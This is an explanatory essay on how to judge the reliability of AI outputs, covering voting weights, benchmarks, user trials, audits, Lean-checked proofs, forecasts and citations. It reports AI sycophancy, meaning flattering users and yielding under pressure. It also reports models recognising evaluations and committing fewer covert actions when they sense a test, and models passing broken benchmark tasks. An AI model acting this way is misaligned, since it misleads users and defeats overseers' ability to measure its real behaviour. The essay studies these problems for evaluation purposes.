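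For an individual, the two views often lead to the same answer. Each of the eleven people is right 70% of the time and the AI 85%, so someone with no special information should side with the AI whenever it disagrees with her, even if she counts her own judgement as evidence. If all eleven do this, the majority is right only 85% of the time. Lange's account protects the group when someone has a reason to depart from the default, but not in routine cases.

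The group does much better if people write down their own judgements before they see the AI's. If it then gives each of the eleven people one vote and the AI two, it is right about 95% of the time, compared with 92% for the people alone. Two votes is about the right weight for the AI because the best weight for an independent voter is proportional to the logarithm of the odds that the voter is right, and log(0.85/0.15) is about twice log(0.7/0.3). The group in the original example therefore lost accuracy because it discarded the private judgements, rather than because it used the AI.

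### When a shared adviser is still the better choice

Many uses of AI involve no pooling of judgments. If eleven patients see eleven doctors about different complaints, nobody combines the diagnoses by vote. Doctors who are right 70% of the time will make 3.3 wrong diagnoses between them on average, and doctors who follow a system that is right 85% of the time will make 1.65. Correlation between the errors does not change these averages. Since there is no vote, it would be wrong to give these patients worse care to keep the doctors' judgments diverse.

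Correlation does change how errors cluster. If all eleven patients ask whether the same two drugs are safe together, the shared system is wrong for all of them 15% of the time, while eleven independent doctors would all be wrong less than twice in a million. This matters most where harm grows faster than the number of errors. Eleven power stations shutting down at once do more harm than eleven separate shutdowns, whereas eleven patients using the wrong rash cream suffer the same total harm whether or not the errors coincide.

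Kim and colleagues studied algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers use the same system, by simulating a labour market with real CVs and job descriptions. When each of twenty firms interviewed its top quarter of applicants, ranking them at random would have left about 0.3% of applicants without an interview. When each firm instead used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none, although some of them may have been unsuitable for the job. But when firms competed for the same applicants, those who found jobs got employers they liked better if all the firms shared one model, because the favoured applicants received several offers and could choose. Firms did worst when they all used one randomly chosen model. They did best with the latest model from each AI company, even though those models' errors were more correlated than those of a random selection, because accuracy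 mattered more to the firms' results than diversity.

A shared mistake can also be easier to correct. If eleven doctors have eleven different misconceptions, someone has to find and correct each one, but a single update can correct a system they all use. This is a strong reply when errors soon become obvious, as with a wrong exchange rate. It is weaker for a missed diagnosis or a subtly false summary of the law, because the first sign of such an error is often a disagreement between two competent people, and users who repeat the same system's answer won't disagree. Each user can also reasonably hope that someone else will find the error, since one correction serves everyone. A society that relies on a shared system therefore gets the full benefit of easier correction only if someone has the job of looking for the system's mistakes.

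## Finding out how often the outputs are right in real use

Anyone checking an AI system for mistakes must first decide what to look for. "This chatbot gives good medical advice" is too vague to test. A testable claim might be that when adults in Denmark describe new symptoms in their own words to the version released in March, at least 90% then choose the right level of care, and at most one in a thousand of those who need an ambulance stays at home.

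A claim about how often an AI system is right specifies the outputs, the version, the users and the errors, and a change in any of them can change the result. A system may give good advice about symptoms but bad advice about drug doses. Its results may also differ between doctors and patients, who describe symptoms differently, and an update may behave differently from the tested version. The tester also has to decide how to count refusals, because a system that declines every hard question will be right about most of the questions it answers.

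Overall accuracy doesn't show which answers are wrong. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have a serious infection. A program that declares everyone healthy is right 95% of the time. A program that finds all 50 infections but raises 50 false alarms is also right 95% of the time, but only the second program is useful to a doctor.

### Which mistakes matter more

Evidence rarely settles a question completely, so anyone who announces a finding has to decide how much evidence is enough. Requiring less evidence means accepting more false claims but rejecting fewer true ones. Philosophers call the risks of making these two kinds of error inductive risks. Irzik and Kurtulmus illustrate them with two teaching assistants who supervise exams in separate rooms and each report a student for cheating. Their professor considers both assistants honest and competent, but is particularly worried about accusing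 an innocent student. One assistant shares this worry, while the other cares more about catching every cheater. The professor can trust both reports, but has more reason to act on the first assistant's.

Basic trust requires only the four conditions given earlier. When public welfare is at stake, enhanced trust also requires that scientists share the public's view of the risks and that the public has good reasons to believe they do. Irzık and Kurtulmus, in *Well-Ordered Science and Public Trust in Science*, give the example of a cautious investor who asks three people whether to put all her money into a new company. All three say yes. She should ignore the one who knows nothing about investment. She should invest only some of her money on the word of a competent adviser who enjoys taking risks, but she can invest all of it on the word of a competent adviser who is as cautious as she is. People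 with only basic trust in a source can still act on what it tells them, but they should take their own precautions.

A short calculation shows how the same advice can suit one group and not another. Suppose a system estimates that a patient has an infection with probability p. Treating a healthy patient costs F (a false alarm), and failing to treat an infected one costs M (a miss). The expected cost of treatment is (1 − p)F, and the expected cost of doing nothing is pM. Treatment is therefore better if

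p > F / (F + M)

If a miss is nine times worse than a false alarm, doctors should treat anyone whose probability of infection exceeds 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. The table shows the expected harm for 1,000 patients who each have a 20% probability of infection, counting one false alarm as one unit.

| Patients | Cost of a miss | Threshold | Cost of treating all | Cost of treating none |
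|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frail and elderly | 9 | 10% | 800 | 1,800 |
| Young and healthy | 1 | 50% | 800 | 200 |

A system that recommends treatment when its estimate is above 10% serves the frail patients well, but the young patients would do better to ignore it in these cases, even though its estimates are equally accurate for them. A hospital that tested the system only on its elderly wards could have excellent evidence that it works there and still be wrong to recommend it to students.

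Developers often choose the threshold, and users may never see it. An answer such as "this is probably nothing to worry about" depends on an unstated judgment about how much risk is tolerable. A system could instead report the probability and let each clinic or patient choose a threshold. That works only if people know how to use the probabilities and the probabilities are accurate, meaning that about 20 in every 100 patients with an estimate of 20% are infected.

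Irzik and Kurtulmus suggest two ways for the public to learn whether experts share its view of the risks. In citizens' juries and similar forums, a small representative group questions scientists for days or weeks and tells them which errors it fears most. A diverse scientific community is also more likely to reflect the whole public's concerns, although scientific training may give its members values that outsiders don't share. They concede that enhanced trust is hard to maintain when the public disagrees widely about the risks. A forum with equal numbers of frail and healthy patients could not find one threshold that suits everyone, but it could find that two are needed.

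### What one user's experience can show

Suppose the engineer who kept a year of records had checked 300 of the chatbot's answers and found no errors. If the true error rate is e, the probability of this result is (1 − e)^300. For an error rate of 1%, that is about 5%, so she can be fairly confident that the rate is below 1%, but not that it is much lower. By what statisticians call the rule of three, a tester who finds no errors in n answers can exclude, with 95% confidence, only error rates above about 3/n.

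If the system makes one mistake in every thousand answers, she has a 74% chance of finding no mistakes in 300 answers. That error rate might be acceptable to her, but if people ask the system a billion questions, they will receive about a million wrong answers. Somebody would have to check about 3,000 answers without finding a mistake to rule out an error rate above 0.1%, and about three million to rule out a rate above one in a million.

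Even this calculation assumes that she notices every mistake. If she would notice only half of them, 300 apparently correct answers rule out only error rates above about 2%. Most users are in a worse position, since they tend to ask about things they don't know, where they are least able to spot an error. The calculation also assumes that the answers she checked are a random sample of those that matter, so 300 correct unit conversions are almost no evidence that legal advice will be correct.

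### Users reward agreement

Developers can collect reactions from millions of users, so small samples are not a problem. But reactions show whether people liked an answer, and people can like a wrong answer because it agrees with them. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for a system's tendency to flatter users and defer to their views.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company released a sycophantic version of GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT. In one stage of training, the model writes responses, the company scores them using several reward signals, and it adjusts the model to produce more of the high-scoring ones. The April 2025 update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This and other changes had each looked beneficial on their own, but the company believes that together they weakened the main signal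 that had kept sycophancy in check. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

Before the launch, the company's standard evaluations of the update looked good, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests used to decide whether to launch measured sycophancy. The company acted on the users' reactions, finished the rollout on 25 April and began to withdraw the update three days later. User ratings played a part in both training and testing, which weakens this evidence. A model that has learned to earn thumbs-up ratings will probably do well in a trial that counts them, even if its answers are no better.

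*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments, with 1,604 participants, on how flattering answers about personal conflicts affect trust. In one, participants imagined themselves in a dispute where online readers had judged them to be in the wrong, then read an AI response that either took their side or did not. In the other, they discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI. Participants rated the AI that took their side 6% to 8% higher for capability and reliability and 6% to 9% higher for integrity, and said they were 13% more likely to use it again. The flattering AI left them more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, yet they described it as objective or fair about as often as the other one.

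In the live experiment, though, the researchers instructed the comparison model to treat the user's actions as unjustified and morally unacceptable. The result therefore shows only that people trust an AI that approves of them more than one that condemns them, not that they prefer flattery to a fair assessment.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared more moderate versions by instructing GPT-5.4-mini to be objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic, and also using it without these instructions (the default). They asked each version questions about common misconceptions, then repeatedly pressed it to accept another answer. Under this pressure, the objective version was right 81.9% of the time, the default 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7%. In two further studies, about 400 people discussed policy questions with one of the four versions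 or received its feedback on emails they had written. They rated the objective version as less trustworthy than the default, and as less respectful and satisfying than all the others. The sycophantic versions did not score significantly higher than the default, and the quality of the final emails did not differ significantly between the versions.

The accuracy scores and the trust ratings come from different tasks, so participants may not have seen the objective version get answers right that the others got wrong. They might have trusted it more if they had asked factual questions and later learned the answers. But users often don't learn the answers, and participants in that position reported more trust in a version that gave way under pressure more often than the objective one did.

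Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found that a somewhat sycophantic AI can still improve decisions. Their 1,500 participants faced tasks drawn from a set of 30, such as forecasting the stock market, dividing money and updating a probability. Participants first said which way they were leaning, and some then consulted an AI before deciding. The AI gave 63% more arguments for the participants' initial leanings than against them. But it moved their choices away from those leanings by 0.22 standard deviations on average, and it made answers 0.12 standard deviations more accurate on tasks with a correct answer. The researchers suggest that it supplied enough useful information and counterarguments to outweigh the flattery. Of the 249 experts they surveyed, 82% predicted that the AI would push people further towards what they already favoured.

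When the researchers instructed the AI to be more sycophantic, participants found it less useful and less enjoyable. This fits the other experiments if people rate an assistant lower for being less agreeable than they are used to, but not higher for being more agreeable. Competition for users might then prevent extreme flattery while still discouraging developers from making their models more willing to disagree. High ratings are poor evidence of reliability, because a more accurate system can receive lower ones.

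### Tests with an answer key

A benchmark avoids this problem because it scores each answer against a standard that doesn't depend on whether anyone liked it. It is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, so it is easy to repeat and useful for comparing systems. But the tasks or the scoring may be wrong, and the system may already have seen the answers.

SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard programming benchmark, had both faults. It consists of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. A model receives a description of the problem and the existing code, changes the code, and passes if the new code passes tests the model has not seen. To build the benchmark, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 problems from an earlier one, with three engineers per problem, and remove the defective ones, but many defects survived. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures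 frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a February audit of 138 problems that one of its older models had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests rejected working solutions because they required details the description never mentioned, such as a function with a particular name. Others tested for extra features that nobody had requested.

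That amounts to about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If all of them were impossible, even a perfect programmer would score only about 84%. The best model at the time scored 80.9%, so flaws in the benchmark would account for most of the gap between that and a perfect score.

The problems and their solutions were also public, and developers train models on public code. Researchers call a benchmark contaminated when a model has trained on the material used to test it. OpenAI used one model to question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the benchmark. All three could reproduce the original solution or exact details of the description for at least some problems. One OpenAI model had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible, and in at least one case its written reasoning included information from the software's release notes. Faulty tests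 had therefore lowered the scores while contamination had raised them, and no one could tell from the score alone how much each had changed it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

OpenAI had recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Software engineers judged 249 tasks broken, while a review by AI agents, in which a researcher made the final judgement, found 200. Some tests were too strict, as before, but others were so lax that an incomplete solution could pass.

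The best models' pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro had meanwhile risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, only about 512 are sound, so a model that scored 80.3% by passing about 587 tasks must have passed at least 75 broken ones. It may have done so by submitting incomplete solutions, guessing what the tests required or remembering the original code. The models had almost certainly improved, but a society would be misreading the score if it took it as the share of programming work they can do correctly.

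### Systems that recognise a test

A benchmark with sound questions and secret answers can still mislead if a system behaves differently during tests. Volkswagen deliberately installed software in its cars that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during those tests. An AI model can learn to recognise a test without anyone intending it, since tests often have unusually neat problems, invented companies or obvious temptations to misbehave.

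Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. In a random pair with one of each, the best model would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. These models were from early 2025, and later ones may well be better.

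A model's ability to recognize a test matters only if it changes what the model does. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) presents evidence that it does. The researchers trained OpenAI models to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding relevant information. In one model, the rate of such actions fell from 13% to 0.4% across a wide range of tests. But the models also mentioned more often in their reasoning that they might be in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness itself reduced covert actions. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in ordinary use.

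This problem affects some claims much more than others. Noticing that it is being tested doesn't help a model work out an unfamiliar diagnosis, so a high score on medical knowledge is probably not inflated much. It is easier for a model to behave well because it is being tested. If testers want to know whether an assistant reports its own failures honestly, a larger test of the same kind may only produce more examples of how it behaves when observed. They can make their scenarios more realistic, or examine records of real use that the model had no reason to regard as a test.

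### Trials with the people who will use the system

Benchmarks usually leave out the user. Bean and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, measured how much difference that makes. They wrote ten medical scenarios and asked 1,298 people in Britain to identify conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from self-care to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned each participant to use one of three language models or, in the control group, any other source they liked.

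When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right course of action in 56.3%. People who consulted the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the control group. The conversations showed some of the reasons. Participants left out important symptoms, models misunderstood what people told them, and people did not always pick out the correct suggestion when a model offered several. The researchers also replaced the participants with patients simulated by another AI, but these simulations did not predict how real people would fail.

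The three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) date from 2024, and current ones are much more capable. A newer model might ask about the missing symptoms or state its main advice more clearly, so the trial's figures are not a sound estimate of how well people do with chatbots today. The participants were also acting out written cases, and someone with real chest pain might describe it better, or panic and describe it worse. But the gap between 94.9% and 34.5% is strong evidence that a model's score when tested alone can't replace a trial with users. A health ministry that wants to recommend a current chatbot to the public needs a new trial of that chatbot.

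### Trials inside a working service

The most convincing evidence comes from introducing a system into a real service for a randomly chosen half of the people and following what happens to both halves. The MASAI trial did this for breast cancer screening in Sweden, with more than 100,000 women. For one half, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is usual. For the other half, an AI system gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the mammograms with lower scores, and two read those with the highest.

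When a woman receives a clear screening result, nobody knows at first whether a cancer was missed. The researchers therefore counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear result and before the next screening is due. In the final results, published in *The Lancet*, Gommers and colleagues (2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial aimed only to show that the AI-supported procedure was not appreciably worse, and it did. Screening found 80.5% of the cancers with AI support and 73.8% without it, and 98.5% of healthy women in both groups correctly received a clear result. Earlier results from the trial showed that the AI-supported procedure reduced the number of readings by 44%.

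This is much better evidence than a benchmark score because it includes the radiologists, the patients and the consequences. It supports the claim that, in Swedish screening, this system and experienced radiologists working together in this way did at least as well as two radiologists. It does not support replacing the radiologists altogether, and it can't show how the system would perform with different equipment or in a population with different rates of disease. Finding more cancers can also lead to unnecessary treatment, since some of them would never have caused harm, and women may differ over how much unnecessary treatment they would accept to avoid a missed cancer.

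Such trials need many participants and are slow. Interval cancers are so rare that the main comparison in MASAI depended on about 175 of them, despite the trial's size. The researchers enrolled women from 2021 to 2022 and published the final results in 2026. A company that updates its chatbot every few weeks could release dozens of versions in that time. Regulators can ask the maker of a screening system to keep the tested version in use, or to show that a new one performs at least as well on the old images. This is harder with a general assistant that people use for thousands of purposes.

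### Audits of everyday answers

For general assistants, a more practical method is to have competent people mark a large number of answers. The European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC did this for news in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put questions about the news to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages and assessed about 3,000 answers. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sources were missing, misleading or wrong in 31%, and 20% had major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated information.

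The 45% includes answers with a correct fact and a bad citation, so a reader who only wants to know whether the facts are right should look at the 20%. The 45% is also an average across products that differed widely. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, while the other three had them in 30% to 37%. The journalists tested free versions in mid-2025, and the companies have since replaced those models. Broadcasters also have a stake in the result, because AI assistants compete with them for readers and use their work.

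The choice of questions is a more basic limitation. The broadcasters asked a common set of about 30 questions, plus some of their own, and often told the assistants to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. Ordinary users ask different questions and rarely add such an instruction. An assistant that misunderstands an event may also repeat the mistake in every language, so 3,000 answers to a few dozen questions provide less information than answers to 3,000 different questions. The effective number of answers can be calculated in the same way as the effective number of AI judges in a group.

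An auditor could estimate the error rate in real use more directly by drawing answers at random from the system's actual conversations, while protecting users' privacy, and having specialists check them. If 20% of 3,000 randomly chosen answers were wrong, the true rate would probably be within about 1.5 percentage points of that figure. The auditor would need the developer's records and specialists who can establish the right answers, because many everyday answers, unlike proofs or forecasts, have no simple test of whether they are right. Even a random sample that measures common errors well can miss rare ones. If one answer in 100,000 contained advice that could kill someone, a sample of 3,000 would have a 97% chance of including no such answer, though a billion answers would include about 10,000 of them.

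## Outputs that can be checked one by one

People can verify some outputs without knowing how often the system is right. If an AI system states that 8,051 is 83 times 97, anyone can multiply the two numbers, which is easier than searching for the factors. Someone who has done the multiplication no longer needs to trust the system, because the arithmetic is her reason for believing the answer. Even if the system got most other factorisations wrong, that would give her no reason to doubt this one.

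Checking takes work, though, and as with the clinics' trials, each user may wait for somebody else to do it. But if 1,000 engineering firms use the same AI-generated formula for the strength of a bolted joint, one specialist can check it for all of them.

One check can serve everybody only if everybody uses the same output and the check gives people who did not carry it out good reason to trust that output. If a specialist only publishes a letter of approval, the firms that use the output have to trust the specialist. If the check is easy to repeat, any firm that doubts the result can run it again, and somebody would soon expose a checker who lied. Machine-checked mathematics comes closest to meeting these conditions.

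### What a proof assistant does

Mathematicians have traditionally relied on each other to find mistakes in proofs, which is slow and fallible. On 20 November 2026, Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, posted a proof by Alessandro Masullo of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Masullo wrote it without AI. According to a Russian news report, *Гипотезу Римана попытались доказать дважды с публикациями в один день* (2026), the mathematician Brian Conrad had studied the proof for several months and so far thought well of it. Within eight hours of its publication, other mathematicians reported errors they had found with the help of AI models.

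A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. Lean, which Microsoft developed in the early 2010s to verify software, is one of them. To prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even, a user would:

1. define "even": n is even if there is a whole number k such that n = k + k;
2. state the theorem: for all a and b, if a is even and b is even, then a + b is even;
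3. supply a proof: if a = k + k and b = m + m, then k + m is the number required, because (k + k) + (m + m) = (k + m) + (k + m).

Lean translates the proof into elementary steps. A small part of the program, the kernel, then checks each step against a fixed set of logical rules. If the user had offered k − m instead of k + m, the equation would not hold and the kernel would reject the proof.

This procedure doesn't depend on who wrote the proof. Lean includes large programs that search for missing steps, and an AI system can write the whole file, but the kernel rejects any faulty steps they propose. People therefore need to trust a small, fixed program instead of the author. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have also written the kernel in several programming languages, and that a bug in one version is unlikely to be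 in another. This makes agreement between kernels much better evidence than agreement between chatbots, which often choose the same wrong answer.

The kernel establishes only that the formal statement follows from the definitions and axioms. People still have to trust, or examine, four things:

| What people still trust | How it could go wrong | How outsiders can check it |
|---|---|---|
| The formal statement | It may differ from the theorem that the author announced | Specialists read it; it is usually much shorter than the proof |
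| The definitions | A wrong definition can make a theorem trivial | Specialists read them and try them on familiar examples |
| The axioms | An extra axiom may assume the result or contradict the others | Lean can list every axiom that a proof uses |
| The kernel | A bug may let a false step through | Anyone can run the proof through an independent kernel |

In the example, a user who typed "n = k" instead of "n = k + k" would define every whole number as even. The kernel would still accept a proof of the theorem, but the theorem would be worthless. The list of axioms also shows whether the author used the keyword "sorry", which makes Lean accept a claim without proof.

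With a proof assistant, people can check proofs that nobody could read. On the same day that Vakil posted Masullo's proof, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of the company's AI model, Claude, and provided about 17 million lines of Lean code. A day later, the non-profit that develops Lean had run the code through its checker and declared "full confidence" in the proof. Nautilus' *From Solving to "Digesting"* says the proof is about 250,000 pages long and predicts that human mathematicians will need a while to be satisfied. It also describes the result as a proof of the generalised hypothesis, whereas Hindustan Times describes it as a proof of the ordinary one. Someone could settle which is correct by reading the formal statement, but not by running the checker again.

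### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for settling whether they can break down for a fluid that starts out moving smoothly. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced in September that they can, with the fluid's speed growing without limit in a finite time. About 10,000 AI agents running on an unreleased model found the proof 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first of them. GPT-6 Astra, a less capable model, took another 17 hours to write and verify a Lean version. OpenAI published the Lean code and a written proof.

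The exact statement matters here too. The official problem has four versions, and OpenAI claims to have settled the two in which an outside force may act on the fluid. In its solution, the fluid starts at rest and a smooth force sets it moving. OpenAI says this resolves the prize problem, but the proof leaves open whether a fluid can break down without an outside force. OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize, and IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reported soon after the announcement that the Clay institute had not accepted the proof.

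The Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). They have less reason to be confident in the written proof, because *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) found that it does not match the Lean proof.

They give a simple example of how this can happen. The polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They wrote a faulty proof of this, which factorised the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1), and asked GPT-6 Astra to turn it into Lean code. The model used the right factors and produced a correct proof, which Lean accepted, but the written proof was still wrong.

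In the Navier–Stokes paper, one intermediate result bounds the first m derivatives of a function by using m + 4 derivatives of another. The closest Lean theorem needs m + 5, so it proves less. Another bound and the argument for it also differ from their Lean counterparts. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. So there is strong evidence for the theorem, but a mathematician who wants to use the paper's intermediate results elsewhere cannot rely on the Lean check.

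Bastounis and colleagues also argue that translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, harder than the halting problem. No computer can solve that problem, which is to determine whether any given program will ever stop. But their result concerns all possible texts, so it doesn't prevent specialists from comparing one paper with its code, as the three of them did.

### The 722 manuscripts

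On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and that about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports a slightly different figure from a company representative, who said OpenAI had published about half the results without full verification.

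Lean's kernel checks each proof separately, so the model's failures on thousands of other problems don't matter for a result with a Lean proof. Readers of the manuscripts without Lean proofs need some idea of how often the model's unchecked proofs are wrong, and knowing which problems it failed to solve would help them estimate this. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology has called on OpenAI to publish those problems.

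OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts the day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on. The company also corrected proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations in 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. OpenAI says it found the problems in an internal audit, but Infobae credits outside experts with finding the error behind the withdrawals.

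The blogger thezvi reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that the withdrawn manuscripts came from a cluster without Lean proofs. This is expected, since Lean's kernel would have rejected an argument that depended on a wrong sign, but a single error is too little evidence to compare manuscripts with and without Lean proofs. The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, but the error rate is unknown because nobody could have checked all the others in a day.

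By late November, mathematicians still had no machine check for more than half of the proofs. Sutherland expected most of the results to be right or fixable, but thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said he would probably have deleted some of the manuscripts if a stranger had emailed them. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague could not understand the paper on one of that colleague's favourite problems. The model needed about three hours of computation for the average result, while an expert may need months to check a difficult proof. Without formalisation, checking an answer can take far longer than producing it, the reverse of the multiplication example.

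Even a sound proof may not be new, or may not credit the ideas it uses. In August, mathematicians complained that some of the ten results OpenAI had released earlier used other people's ideas without credit, as Howlett reported in *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*. Outsiders also need to see a proof to check it. In October, OpenAI announced that its model had proved part of another Millennium Prize Problem, which concerns the mathematical foundations of particle physics. It withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it, so the public has to rely on the company's claim until the committee releases the proof.

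### Forecasts

Nobody can check a forecast until the event has happened or failed to happen, and even then a single forecast reveals little. If a system gives rain a 70% chance and the day stays dry, 70% may still have been the right probability. People can check a series of forecasts, provided that the forecaster recorded them in advance and counts all of them. A common measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecasts and the outcomes:

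Brier score = (1/n) × Σ(pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here p is the probability that the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. For example:

| Question | Outcome | Ana's forecast | Squared error | Ben's forecast | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will the bill pass? | Yes | 90% | 0.01 | 70% | 0.09 |
| Will the strike end by June? | No | 20% | 0.04 | 30% | 0.09 |
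| Will the minister resign? | No | 60% | 0.36 | 30% | 0.09 |
| Brier score | | | 0.137 | | 0.090 |

Ana was closer on two of the three questions, but Ben has the better score because Ana was badly wrong about the minister. Forecasters also have an incentive to be honest, because exaggeration and excessive caution both worsen their expected score. If the true probability is q, stating p worsens it by (p − q)².

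It takes many questions to tell two good forecasters apart. Suppose their scores differ by 0.02 on average, and the difference on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.15. After n independent questions, the standard error of the average difference is 0.15/√n. To be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, the difference must be at least 1.96 standard errors, so

n = (1.96 × 0.15 / 0.02)² ≈ 216

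Even with 216 questions, a forecaster who really is better by 0.02 would pass this test only about half the time. Raising that chance to 80% requires about 441 questions. If many of the questions concern the same war or election, more are needed, because the forecasters' errors on them are correlated.

A difference of 0.02 is realistic. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute, which compares AI models with people who have exceptional forecasting records, gave those people a difficulty-adjusted score of 0.081 and the best AI model 0.101. In 2026, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a tournament in which people and AI systems forecast current events. The win is good evidence that AI can compete with very good human forecasters on such questions, but weaker evidence that the winner was the best forecaster. With the same standard deviation, two equally skilled forecasters who answered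 50 questions would finish at least 0.02 apart about a third of the time. The winner of a large tournament has also usually been lucky, so high places in several tournaments would be better evidence of skill.

A system's success at forecasting a few months ahead is only weak evidence that its ten-year forecasts are reliable. Suppose the true chance of a coup in some country is 1% a month, and a system estimates 2%. On a one-month question, this error worsens the expected Brier score by 0.0001, which no realistic tournament would detect. Over ten years, the true probability is 1 − 0.99^120, or 70%, but the system's monthly estimate implies 91%. This worsens the expected score by about 0.045, more than 400 times as much. The monthly risk may also change over ten years in ways that short-range questions never test. Some skills do carry over, such as starting from how often similar events have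 happened. But by the time anyone can score today's ten-year forecasts, people will probably have replaced the system that made them.

### Answers with citations

AI assistants often attach links to their answers, so readers can compare a claim with its source. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan et al., 2026) argues that AI systems that take an active part in producing and spreading knowledge should have three verifiable properties: demonstrable competence, falsifiability and intellectually virtuous behaviour. It also calls for technical systems that support provenance, the record of where information came from. A precise citation supports both falsifiability and provenance because it directs the reader to a document that may contradict the claim.

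Few readers open the cited pages, however. In March 2025, the Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of about 900 American adults, who clicked a link in Google's AI summaries on only 1% of their visits to pages with such a summary. Some of them may not have cared whether the summary was right, or may have opened an ordinary search result instead, so the other 99% of visits are not all cases of blind trust. But very few people could have noticed when a cited page did not support the summary.

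AI citations are often wrong. Liu, Zhang and Liang examined four AI search engines in 2023 and found that about 75% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to, and that citations fully supported only about half of the sentences. Those products are now very old, but the broadcasters' 2025 audit still found serious sourcing problems in 31% of answers.

If a quarter of an assistant's citations don't support its claims, a reader who checks five at random has a 76% chance of finding at least one bad one. A few curious readers could quickly discover that an assistant cites badly. But assistants write a new answer for each user, so one reader's check gives others evidence about how reliable the assistant's citations are in general, without confirming the citations in their own answers.

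An accurate citation shows only that the source supports the claim, and the source may be mistaken. Marchal and colleagues cite an estimate that about 9% of published US news articles are at least partly AI-generated. An assistant that cites one of these articles may be relying on another AI's unchecked output, and there may be no evidence behind the claim. To rule this out, a provenance record would have to trace the claim to the interviews, documents or measurements behind the article.

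### Where direct checking runs out

Outputs differ greatly in what it costs to check them. The order below, from cheapest to most expensive, is only approximate:

| Output | What a check requires | Whether one check can serve everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Factorisation | One multiplication | Yes |
| Theorem with a Lean proof | Computer time, and specialists to read the statement and definitions | Yes |
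| Computer program | Tests, which may themselves be faulty | Yes, for the uses that the tests cover |
| Answer with citations | Minutes of reading for each claim | Only if others receive the same answer |
| Written proof without Lean code | Up to months of specialists' time | Yes, if the author publishes the proof |
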